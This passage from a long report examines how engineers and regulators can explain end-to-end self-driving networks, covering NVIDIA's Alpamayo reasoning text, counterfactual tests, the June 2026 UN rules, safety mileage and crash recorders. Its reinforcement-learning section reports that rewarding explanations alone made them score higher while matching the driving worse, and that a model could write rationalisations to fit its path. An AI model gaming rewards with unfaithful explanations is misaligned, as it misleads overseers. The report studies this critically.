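where λ sets how much the readable output counts. The result helps answer the question of what the network has registered. If the car heads for a truck and the decoder shows no truck, perception is the likely fault. Teslarati reports that Tesla's tools for interpreting its network include one that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions within milliseconds. But the planner has its own final layers and may ignore whatever the decoder displays, much as Waymo's planner can act on something that is not in its object list.

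Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model that NVIDIA released in August 2026, can draw boxes around the objects it mentions. NVIDIA compared these boxes with reference boxes by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The model scored 0.71, while a general-purpose model of similar size scored 0.17. A developer can also ask the model in plain language why the car should slow down, but in the published example code, the model answers questions and plans paths in separate runs. According to the model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the question-answering example includes a rear telephoto camera, while the planning example has a front telephoto camera instead. An answer about a truck far ahead may therefore be based on different images than the plan.

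Counterfactual images put a causal question to the planner itself: would the path have been different if this object had not been there? Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, asked it of Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's earlier model, in 210 street scenes from Boston and Singapore. Their software outlined each object in the front camera image, and an image generator painted it out and filled the hole with plausible background. A black rectangle would have been easier to add, but the network might have reacted to the rectangle. Because the model draws its paths partly at random, the researchers averaged several paths for each image and measured

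average deviation = (1/T) × Σ ‖m′(t) − m(t)‖

where m(t) and m′(t) are the average planned positions at moment t with and without the object, and T is the number of moments.

Removing a bus shifted the path by 0.66 metres on average, a truck by 0.51 and a car by 0.35. Red traffic lights mattered more than green ones, at 0.76 metres compared with 0.23. These averages are plausible, but in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. The results for single objects were also unstable: across three runs that differed only in their random draws, about 40% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three.

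Panda and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the scene as a whole and rarely depends on one object. Random variation in the sampled paths could also explain part of the instability. The researchers used an unusual setup for this model, blanking every camera except the front one and supplying a single still image. NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), specifies four cameras with four successive frames each and warns that NVIDIA tested the model only in that arrangement.

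Probes look at activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce for a given scene. An engineer freezes the driving network, records its activations h for thousands of scenes with and without a truck ahead, and fits a small classifier:

probability of a truck = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are the fitted weights, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on new scenes, the activations contain the information that a truck is there. To find out whether the planner uses that information, the engineer has to change the activations and check whether the plan changes. Activation patching, for example, copies activations from a run without the truck into a run with it.

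A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. An engineer who probed ALVINN for lane markings would have learned nothing about the grass. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limitation by building its own dictionary of patterns. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a mixture of a few dictionary entries:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

h′ = W₂f + b₂

The list f records how strongly each entry is present, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

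‖h − h′‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

so that h′ reproduces the original activations while most entries of f stay at zero. People then look at the scenes in which an entry is active and try to name it. An entry that became active whenever grass filled the left of the picture might have warned Pomerleau.

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders mainly on language models, and there is little evidence from driving. Panda and colleagues list them among their tools, but their reported results come from simpler comparisons of activations with and without an object. They also tried a standard technique that translates a language model's intermediate activations into words, but the results were incoherent. For some buses, the word "bus" became more probable after the bus was no longer in the image. They conclude that driving models need their own probes.

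### Written reasoning in NVIDIA's Alpamayo

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and produces both text and a trajectory, so it can give reasons in words. Wayve worked on this early. In 2023 it presented LINGO-1, which commented on driving and answered questions about it but did not control the car. LINGO-2 followed in 2024 and combined commentary and driving in one model. Wayve's researchers also wrote LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes that NVIDIA still uses to test its own models.

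NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the most fully documented current example. The first, Alpamayo-R1, came out in December 2025, and NVIDIA soon renamed it Alpamayo 1. Before it plans a path, the model writes what NVIDIA calls a "chain of causation", one to three sentences that link a driving decision to its causes. In one example, the car is "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers".

The model learns to write these texts from labelled recordings. NVIDIA's researchers found that earlier collections of driving explanations were full of remarks about sunny weather or wide roads, which had not influenced the driving. Some told the driver to be careful without saying what the car did. Others cited events from later in the video that the driver could not have known about. NVIDIA therefore split the work into steps:

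1. Software selects a 20-second clip in which the car makes a clear decision, and marks a moment usually about half a second before the car starts to act.
2. An annotator watches the two seconds before that moment and notes anything that might matter, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light.
3. The annotator watches the next six seconds and picks at most one decision about speed, from a list of seven, and one about position, from a list of eight.
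4. The annotator writes a short explanation that uses only the causes from step 2, along with the route or traffic rules where they apply.

A second annotator checked each label, and auditors rechecked 10–20%. People verified only about a tenth of the 700,000 clips, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest in a similar way. GPT-5 also graded the labels, which could be circular, but its grades matched those of human graders 92% of the time. It scored the structured labels more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form ones.

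Even a perfect label is an observer's inference, because nobody asked the drivers why they braked. The model learns to explain someone else's driving as a careful observer would. Those explanations may often match the reasons for the network's own plan, but nothing in the training text describes the network's computation. NVIDIA now also offers Alpamayo 2 Super for labelling other companies' recordings. By default, it receives the path the car went on to take, so it explains a decision with the outcome already in its input.

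#### From text to trajectory

Alpamayo processes a scene as one sequence: camera images, the car's recent motion, the reasoning text and the trajectory. Each part can depend on everything before it. The language part of the model writes the text. Then a smaller network, the action expert, starts from random noise and corrects it step by step until it has a plan:

a(t + δ) = a(t) + δ × v(a(t), observations, reasoning)

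Here a is a list of 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures. The variable t runs from 0, where the list is pure noise, to 1, where it is a finished plan. The function v is the correction the action expert has learned to make. With δ = 0.1, the process takes ten steps. Simple equations of vehicle motion then turn the list into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

The reasoning text influences the path through v, but so do the images and the recent motion. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how each layer of the action expert uses the language model's stored internal values for the entire sequence. In principle, the action expert could learn to ignore the text and work from the images.

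Models that write reasoning planned better in NVIDIA's tests. On difficult recordings, the researchers let each model propose six paths and measured how far the best one was from the human driver's. The average distance was 0.868 metres with reasoning and 0.994 metres for a model trained on the same clips without it. In 75 hard simulated scenes, reasoning reduced the share of runs in which the car left the road from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Writing 40 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 30 words, took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed for each plan.

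#### What reinforcement learning adds

After this training by imitation, the text sometimes mentioned things that were not in the scene, or contradicted the path. In one case, the text had the car stop at a stop sign and then drive on, while the planned path stopped halfway and never continued. NVIDIA's researchers used reinforcement learning to reduce such errors. The model produces several pairs of text and path for the same scene, each pair gets a reward, and training makes the pairs with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

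- A separate AI model grades the text from 0 to 5 by how well it agrees with the reference explanation.
- A rule-based program awards 1 if the behaviour described in the text matches the path, and 0 if it does not.
- A path scores better if it stays close to the human driver's, avoids collisions and is smooth.

The researchers tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters.

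| Training | Distance from the human path (m) | Grade for the text (0–5) | Text matches path (0–1) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Reward for text | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Rewards for text and match | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| All rewards | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

When the researchers rewarded only the explanations, their grade rose by almost half, but they matched the driving less well. Anyone judging the model by its explanations would have thought it had become more trustworthy. Adding a reward for agreement between the explanation and the path fixed this, but a model could earn that reward by choosing a path from the images and then writing an explanation to match.

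Customers' cars will also run different models from the published Alpamayo ones. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes the published models as "teachers" that run in data centres and that carmakers use to train smaller models for the car. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with these smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027. If a carmaker trained the small model only to copy the teacher's paths, the car would produce no text. The teacher could still generate an explanation of a crash from the recording, but a different network would have made the decision it was explaining.

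### One stopped truck, three methods

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a red traffic light. A truck is waiting at the stop line, its rear 30 metres ahead. The car brakes to stop 4 metres behind the truck. An engineer who wants to know why it braked could use a saliency map, counterfactual images or written reasoning.

A saliency map for the planned braking might be bright on the truck's brake lights and on its lower edge, where it meets the road, and faint on the traffic light. The engineer learns that small changes to the bright areas would alter the braking most. The lower edge may matter because it shows how far away the truck is, but the map cannot confirm this.

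For the counterfactual test, the engineer paints out the truck, the light, and then both. A sensible driving policy might give these results:

| Image | Planned position after 6.4 seconds |
|---|---|
| Original | Stopped at 26 m |
| Truck removed | Stopped at 38 m, at the line |
| Light removed | Stopped at 26 m |
| Both removed | Still moving, at 64 m |

Without the truck, the car brakes just as hard but starts 1.2 seconds later. If objects are ranked by how far removing them moves the car's final position, the truck scores 12 metres and the light scores zero. Removing both moves it by 38 metres, because either one is enough to make the car stop. A test that removes one object at a time will understate causes when any one of them would be enough. Panda and colleagues noticed the same difficulty in real scenes, where a pedestrian on a crossing and two red lights may each be a reason to stop.

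Alpamayo's explanation would probably be that the car is stopping for the truck ahead. Under NVIDIA's labelling rules, annotators should prefer the immediate cause. The rules include a nearly identical example, in which a car that is not first in the queue stops for the vehicle in front rather than for the red light. The explanation would therefore omit the light because of a writing convention, whatever part the light played in the network's computation. This answer is good enough for a passenger, but an engineer who wants to know whether the car would have stopped at the line on an empty road needs the second row of the table.

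### Whether the added explanation is the reason

Rudin's objection, that an explanation can match a model's behaviour without giving its real basis, applies to all these methods, and most strongly to written reasoning, which is the easiest to believe. NVIDIA reports that on its benchmark for reasoning about unusual driving scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 even though it was not planning the car's path. A high score therefore shows that a model can interpret traffic well, but it is not evidence that the model's text gives the real basis for its plan.

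NVIDIA's researchers reply that the model writes its text before planning and that the action expert receives this text as input. They describe reasoning as "a functional component" that improves the driving. The better results with reasoning partly support them. But learning to write about construction barriers may also help the network represent barriers internally, and the planner could benefit from that without using the text. A more direct test is to change the text, keep the images the same, and see whether the path changes.

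Developers also make a more modest argument, which Rudin concedes, that explanations can help engineers find faults. NVIDIA says its reasoning texts help engineers work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. If the text mentions the stopped truck but the path runs into it, the engineer has good reason to start with the action expert. If the text describes an empty road, perception is the better place to start. Either way, the engineer can test the suspicion with counterfactual images or by retraining, and a wrong lead wastes only time.

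This defence works for engineers, but companies may also want to use the explanations outside engineering. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* says that a car that can justify a swerve is easier to "certify, audit, and defend", and calls this "as much a regulatory strategy as a technical one". A regulator or a court usually cannot retrain the model to check what an explanation suggests. If a company offers an explanation as evidence that its car swerved for a good reason, it should first have to show that the explanation influenced the swerve.

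## The case for judging the car by its behaviour

Another answer to opacity is to judge a car by how safely it drives, regardless of how it makes its decisions. This approach relies on tests, crash records and monitoring, so it does not require faithful explanations. In June 2026 the United Nations adopted rules that follow much of this approach, though manufacturers will need more than a good driving record to comply.

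### Drivers and medicines that nobody can fully explain

Every country already licenses drivers whose decisions nobody can inspect. An examiner watches how a learner drives and doesn't ask how the learner's brain turns the view through the windscreen into steering. Drivers can give reasons for what they did, but people's explanations of their own choices may be wrong. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked people which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

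Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgements and instead offer a plausible theory, often the same one an onlooker would give. A driver who says "I braked because of the cyclist" may be inferring the cause afterwards, as NVIDIA's annotators do when they label a recording. Courts and insurers manage with such testimony, so it seems odd to keep a safer machine off the road because its explanations are no better than a driver's.

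The comparison is weak in one respect, however, because a human driving test can be short thanks to how much examiners already know about people. A learner who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. The neural network ALVINN steered well along a highway lined with grass and then swerved at a bridge, a mistake no human learner would make. An examiner can therefore infer less from a network's good driving in a test than from a person's. That is a reason to test networks far more heavily, but not necessarily to demand explanations from them.

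The philosopher Alex John London (2019) makes a similar case from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without being sure why it works. They trust these drugs because of evidence that patients improve. Theories about how a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong, so London doubts that demanding explanations would protect patients. He thinks it could deprive them of more accurate tools. He recommends restricting learned systems to tasks on which their accuracy and reliability have been tested.

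If an opaque system killed half as many people per mile as an inspectable one, a rule requiring the inspectable one would lead to more deaths. Rudin would answer that designers seldom face this choice, because interpretable models often perform as well as opaque ones. Nobody can yet settle whether that is true for driving, since Waymo published no comparative figures when it argued for its own inspectable design.

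Two differences between drugs and cars count against London's analogy. A pill sold this year contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial, whereas a driving network changes with each update. Patients also usually agree to take a drug, but Molly, the girl in the International Telecommunication Union's example, never agreed to share a crossing with a driverless car.

### The UN rules of June 2026

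On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments negotiate vehicle rules under the United Nations, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The two contain much the same requirements but belong to different treaties. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among their supporters. The rules apply to automated driving systems and, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, do not cover driver-assistance systems, so a product such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) falls outside them.

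The central standard is that an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. As Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, explains, it must also pose no unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users. A manufacturer has to satisfy four main requirements:

- It runs a safety management system, meaning a set of company procedures for finding and reducing risks from development until the cars leave service. Auditors check these procedures.
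- It submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the ADS is acceptably safe for its stated use.
- It tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, since no single method is enough.
- It monitors the cars in service, investigates safety-related incidents and reports them to the authorities.

Each car must also carry a data recorder.

The safety case brings together the evidence about how a car behaves. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a set of claims, arguments and evidence about a system's safety within its operational design domain, the conditions in which the maker intends it to drive. A manufacturer might claim, for instance, that its car gives way to pedestrians at crossings after dark. It could argue that the car responds early enough to stop from any speed it is allowed to reach. As evidence,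 it could simulate thousands of crossings with different clothing, rain and glare. It could then repeat a few dozen on a track with a dummy to check that the simulator matches reality, and add recordings from real streets at night. After launch, reports of near misses at crossings would either support the claim or force a revision.

None of this requires the manufacturer to know why its network gives way, but a company with readable intermediate outputs can make a more detailed argument. Waymo could report the distance at which its cars detect pedestrians and how often its validation layer blocks a bad path, while the maker of a pure end-to-end system could report only how the whole car behaved.

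The simulator must also accurately reproduce the features the network relies on. ALVINN would have passed a test in a simulator that drew grass along every bridge. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible, and authorities may ask for audits, demonstrations or more tests.

The rules contain few measurable performance limits, although supporters describe them as performance-based. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Sidley also found no numerical performance requirements in the draft. An approval authority will therefore judge both the car's behaviour and the manufacturer's argument that the car behaves safely.

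The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and technology companies in the United States, supported adopting the GTR but objected that nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful" driver. It also called the rule that an ADS "shall not cause collisions" unachievable, because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and vehicles cannot stop instantly. It complained that the testing provisions cover the qualifications of individual simulation staff but set no benchmark for how much validation is enough.

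The UN lets manufacturers propose their own benchmark. Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the competent and careful driver "a general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, and no single approach is presumed to be best. The working party sent the finished guidance to the forum in November 2026. The rules can therefore fit very different vehicles, but two companies can meet the same standard with different ideas of a careful driver. Britain has also found more basic gaps, and in September it submitted a paper listing requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them.

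### Explanations under the UN rules

Neither Sidley's account of the draft nor Gardner's of the adopted rules mentions a duty to explain why a car made a particular decision. The closest requirements are that manufacturers help investigators interpret the recorder's data and that the system show users at once whether an attempt to switch it on has worked. Manufacturers must also explain why they consider the whole system safe, by showing that they have set safety objectives, identified and reduced hazards, and tested the system thoroughly.

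The rules are technology-neutral, so a manufacturer can seek approval for an end-to-end network as readily as for a modular system. The drafters did discuss artificial intelligence, and in December 2025 the industry associations CLEPA and OICA submitted a paper, *ADS* (2025), to clarify a statement about its use in the draft GTR.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group have proposed that the ADS should tell users when it has abandoned an attempt to hand back control, and why. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal among the papers for an October 2026 meeting. A driver would learn, for example, that the car kept control because the driver's eyes were not on the road, but not why it had changed lanes a minute earlier.

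As of December 2026, neither instrument by itself obliges a manufacturer to do anything.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Effect | Countries that apply it recognise one another's type approvals | Each country decides how to put it into national law |
| Status | Adopted by the forum, with the period for objections still open | Established at UN level in June 2026 |
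| Start date | About January 30, 2027, unless too many countries object | Depends on each country |

The date for Regulation No. 185 comes from a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30. Member countries have six months to object, and the regulation then takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them do. UN News had reported in June that the new framework would start in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

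The United States belongs only to the 1998 treaty. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each member is expected to begin a national process and can notify the UN if it finds that it cannot incorporate the rules. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" write the text into its regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be objective. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with safety cases among the proposed topics, and is taking comments until July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China told the working party in January that its national regulation builds on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions.

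### How many miles are enough

If regulators are to judge cars by their safety record, they need to know how long the record must be. Suppose a system causes or suffers r deaths per mile on average. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is about

e^(−rn)

To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a company needs enough miles that a system with rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

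e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States. Dividing 2.996 by that rate, or 0.000000012 deaths per mile, gives about 250 million miles. NHTSA's estimate for the first half of 2025 was lower, at 1.06 deaths, which raises the result to 283 million. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, made this calculation well known, using an earlier death rate that gave 275 million miles.

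Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, so it is approaching this distance. But its record is not free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include this one. Each death raises the mileage needed:

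| Deaths on the record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.20 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |

Newer services have driven so few miles that their death counts are almost no evidence of how safe they are. Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had covered a total of 10 million miles, a distance that average human drivers would have an 89% chance of covering without a death. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes even more driving than showing that it is below a limit. It requires about 96 deaths, or 8 billion miles at the human rate.

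The national rate is also a rough benchmark. It covers driving on rural roads, in old cars and by drunk drivers, while robotaxis are fairly new vehicles that drive mostly in cities. City driving kills fewer people per mile, so a fair benchmark would probably be lower, and the distance needed to test robotaxis against it would be greater.

#### Comparisons based on injuries

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates much sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, found 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles for Waymo and 2.8 for human drivers. In 2025 the same group published a larger comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles up to January of that year. They compared Waymo's crashes, taken from the reports that NHTSA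 requires, with human crash rates for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same cities.

Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%, and 91% fewer intersection crashes severe enough to set off an airbag. It also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash. It had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, though that figure is based on only a few Waymo crashes.

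These are the best data available on any driverless service, and they strongly suggest that Waymo's cars injured fewer people per mile than human drivers would have on the same streets. The researchers work for Waymo, and the company supplies the mileage, but outsiders can check the crash reports. Human crash rates are less certain because many minor crashes go unreported, but underreporting is unlikely to explain differences this large, particularly for crashes that set off airbags. The results do not apply to Tesla, Wayve or other companies whose cars use different software. They also do not show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, because deaths may not fall in proportion to injuries.

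### New software and rare events

Software updates weaken any argument based on accumulated miles, because the total includes miles driven by many versions of a company's network and passengers ride with only the latest. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would need 50 weeks on unchanged software to reach 250 million miles, and few companies would leave a known fault unfixed for that long to finish a test.

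Companies can reply that common outcomes, such as injury crashes, are enough to catch a bad update. Human drivers have 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, so a new version would need to drive only 1.1 million miles without one, or 2.25 million with two, to show that it was better. The same fleet would cover that distance in a few days, but it would be testing the new version on the public. A version that injures fewer people overall could also contain a new and deadly fault.

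A fault that kills once in 300 million miles has roughly an even chance of staying hidden through 200 million miles of driving, yet it would add deaths equal to more than a quarter of the rate for human drivers. A human driver with a strange blind spot endangers the people near one car, but a software fault would be shared by every car running the same software. If a company expanded its fleet tenfold, its cars would encounter the situation that triggers the fault about ten times as often.

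Injury counts can also miss dangerous behaviour. The school-bus fault that led Waymo to recall its software would not have appeared in injury statistics until a car hit a child. Checks on behaviour revealed the fault without anyone having to explain the network, which supports the case for monitoring, but they found it only after cars had broken the law on public roads.

Regulators hope to learn from such warnings before anyone is hurt. At the October 2026 meeting, the European Commission presented a test of two simple measures on recordings of ordinary drivers, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on following distance ranked a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. One based on the time left before a collision did so about 83% of the time. These results may not apply to automated cars, because a network that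 has failed to detect a pedestrian may drive smoothly and keep a proper distance from the car ahead until it hits the pedestrian.

### The UN debate on end-to-end systems

Japan, which helped lead the drafting of the UN rules, raised the problem of end-to-end driving at the same meeting. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper, Japan said these systems respond flexibly to traffic and have less need for detailed maps. But it was concerned that their black-box nature limits visibility into their decisions and makes it difficult to reproduce results and find the root cause of an accident. All three concerns matter even to a regulator who cares only about behaviour.

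Poor reproducibility weakens the tests. If a network chooses its path partly at random, one successful run on a track shows only one of the paths it might take. A car that fails to stop for a dummy once in 100 attempts will pass a single test 99% of the time. By the same formula as for deaths, the manufacturer would need about 300 consecutive successful runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and those runs would cover only one scene.

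Monitoring is less effective when root causes are hard to find. The rules require manufacturers to investigate incidents and use what they learn to improve their assessment of hazards. The maker of an end-to-end system may be able to report only that the car failed to brake, that engineers retrained it on similar scenes, and that it now brakes in all of them. If the real cause was something like ALVINN's grass, the new training scenes may contain the same misleading clue. The safety case has a similar problem, since engineers who don't know what a network responds to may leave out the hazard that matters. People who judge cars by their behaviour therefore need explanations for engineers more than they need explanations for passengers and courts.

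Japan wants the group to identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need rules of their own, and then draft amendments. It has not yet proposed a specific requirement.

Approval authorities may also not know how to assess the way a company develops its AI. When Britain and Germany proposed a separate UN working group on AI in vehicles in March 2025, they said that the authorities "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes" (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*, 2025). The forum set up the group to review existing standards and write guidance on good practice. A year later, Sweden was still asking for clarity on how authorities should assess AI.

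In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed to the group that manufacturers run an AI management system alongside those they already have for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The system would cover how a company collects data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the results. Authorities would regulate the company's processes, so they would not need special tests for AI products or have to reapprove each updated model.

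The Dutch proposal deals with the problem of updates, since no authority could wait for 250 million miles of driving after each one. But it moves regulation further from the car's behaviour and does no more to explain the network's decisions. A company could follow every procedure for handling its data and still train a network that steers by the grass. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation made a similar objection to the GTR's management requirements, writing that "process regulation does not establish a safety performance floor". Process audits would be safer if they supplemented demanding tests of each new version rather than replacing them.

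The group responsible for amending the UN rules is due to begin its next phase in The Hague on December 7, and its topics include end-to-end systems. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2028 as the target for interim drafts and January 2029 for final ones. If Regulation No. 185 takes effect on schedule, authorities could be approving end-to-end cars for a year or more before they have rules written specifically for those cars.

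## The case for recording decisions so that outsiders can audit them

Crash statistics can show that a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers would, but they are little help to someone hit by one of its cars, who needs to know what happened in the seconds around the crash. Another answer to opacity is to make cars keep trustworthy records of those seconds and let people outside the company examine them. On this view, holding a company to account depends more on records and access to them than on having a network that anyone can understand.

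Whether recording decisions is enough for accountability depends partly on how accountability is defined. Omeiza and colleagues cite two definitions. Doshi-Velez and her co-authors define it as the ability to determine whether a decision met the relevant standards, and to hold someone responsible if it did not. An investigator can do this by comparing a car's recorded speed and braking with the standard, without knowing why the network chose them. The political scientist Richard Mulgan also requires whoever answers for an action to explain it, which a recorder alone cannot do. A company could still explain why it judged the car safe enough to release, which may be the decision that most deserves an explanation.

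### The Molly problem

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) ran a focus group on AI for driving from January 2020 to September 2022, with more than 350 participants. The group based its work on the case of Molly, the girl hit by an empty self-driving car when there were no witnesses. It reduced an investigation to four questions: whether the system understood the situation, whether it understood the hazards, whether it took the right action to reduce the risk, and whether its behaviour endangered anyone.

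The group also surveyed people about what the car should be able to recall. Its chair, Bryn Balcombe, presented the results in ITU's *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023).

| What the car should recall | Respondents who expected it |
|---|---|
| Time of the collision | 99% |
| Location of the collision | 99% |
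| Speed at the collision | 98% |
| Whether it detected Molly | 96% |
| When it detected her | 96% |
| Whether it detected her as a human | 91% |
| When it detected her as a human | 90% |
| When it identified the risk of a collision | 93% |
| Whether it acted to reduce the risk | 97% |
| When it acted | 98% |
| What action it took | 96% |

The presentation does not report how many people responded or how the group found them, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public wants. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing that a car should remember something. The list itself is more informative. It includes only facts about the event, not why the network responded as it did.

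Five of the items, however, depend on a perception output that people can read, which a pure end-to-end network lacks. The focus group proposed that every driving system convert its internal picture of the road into a common format that includes each object's position, speed, size and classification, the system's confidence, and how long it had been tracking the object. A separate safety-assessment program would receive this data.

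An end-to-end car would need an extra decoder to record what it detects, so its log could contain "pedestrian" while the car planned its path as if the road were empty. The entry would still be useful evidence that the information was available somewhere in the system. But the possible mismatch means good records depend partly on the inspectable design that Rudin and Waymo favour.

### A flight recorder for robots

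*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, is the best-known argument for recording decisions. It proposes that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the system's internal state. Winfield and Jirotka called the recorder "ethical" because they considered it essential for finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so for deciding who is responsible. They also doubted that the public would trust such machines without one.

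The comparison with aviation is helpful, but aircraft recorders work as well as they do because independent investigators have the legal power to seize them and publish what they find. A car company that installs the same device but controls all access to the data leaves out that outside scrutiny, which matters more than the device.

Winfield also led work on IEEE 7001-2021, the engineering association IEEE's voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard defines levels of transparency, from 0 (none) to 5, separately for five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At one of the middle levels for users, a user can ask what the system just did and immediately get a short explanation. At the next level, the user can ask what it would do in some other situation. Accident investigators depend mainly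 on recorded data.

The separate scales fit the different needs of passengers, engineers and courts. If a car had an excellent recorder for investigators but told its passengers almost nothing, a buyer or regulator could see both facts. But the standard leaves them to decide which level a car needs, and a high level for users does not guarantee that the explanations are faithful.

### What the law makes a car record

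UN Regulation No. 185 includes rules for the DSSAD, the car's on-board recorder. These rules began as guidance, which the UN vehicle forum endorsed in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). The drafters then moved them into an annex of the regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* records.

According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the guidance called for two kinds of data. The recorder makes time-stamped entries for events such as the system being switched on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, or falling back to a safer state. Around a trigger such as a collision, it also stores measurements over time, including the car's motion and sensor information.

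The draft regulation left blank whether that series must include pictures. A correction in April 2026 required images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group accepted the change. The last amendments before the June vote also changed the recording specifications, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary does not give the final interval. At 50 km/h a car covers 97 metres in seven seconds, so images from the seven seconds before the trigger would usually include the moment when a pedestrian came into view.

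Governments were also still negotiating what the recorder should store about the car's perception. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a February proposal from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom on "detected objects" and the precision of the data. Those details determine whether an investigator can answer the survey's questions about when the car detected Molly.

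The EU already had its own rules for driverless shuttles, robotaxis in fixed areas, vehicles on fixed routes and automated parking. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission has since amended, lists 17 kinds of event. They include switching the system on, requests to a remote operator, the start of emergency operation, a system failure and a detected collision. For each event the car must store:

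- what happened and, "as appropriate", the reason;
- the date, and the time to within one second;
- the GPS position;
- the software version.

The list contains no images, detected objects or planned path. It would cover the time and place of Molly's collision and the start of any emergency manoeuvre, but not her position on the road, her speed of approach or whether the car had detected her. The list does have a field for a reason, but this helps only as far as the manufacturer's software can fill it in.

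The EU rules do more to protect the data. It must survive a crash and a loss of power, resist tampering, and be readable through the car's standard diagnostic port. The manufacturer must provide instructions for reading it. EU and national law determine who may read it.

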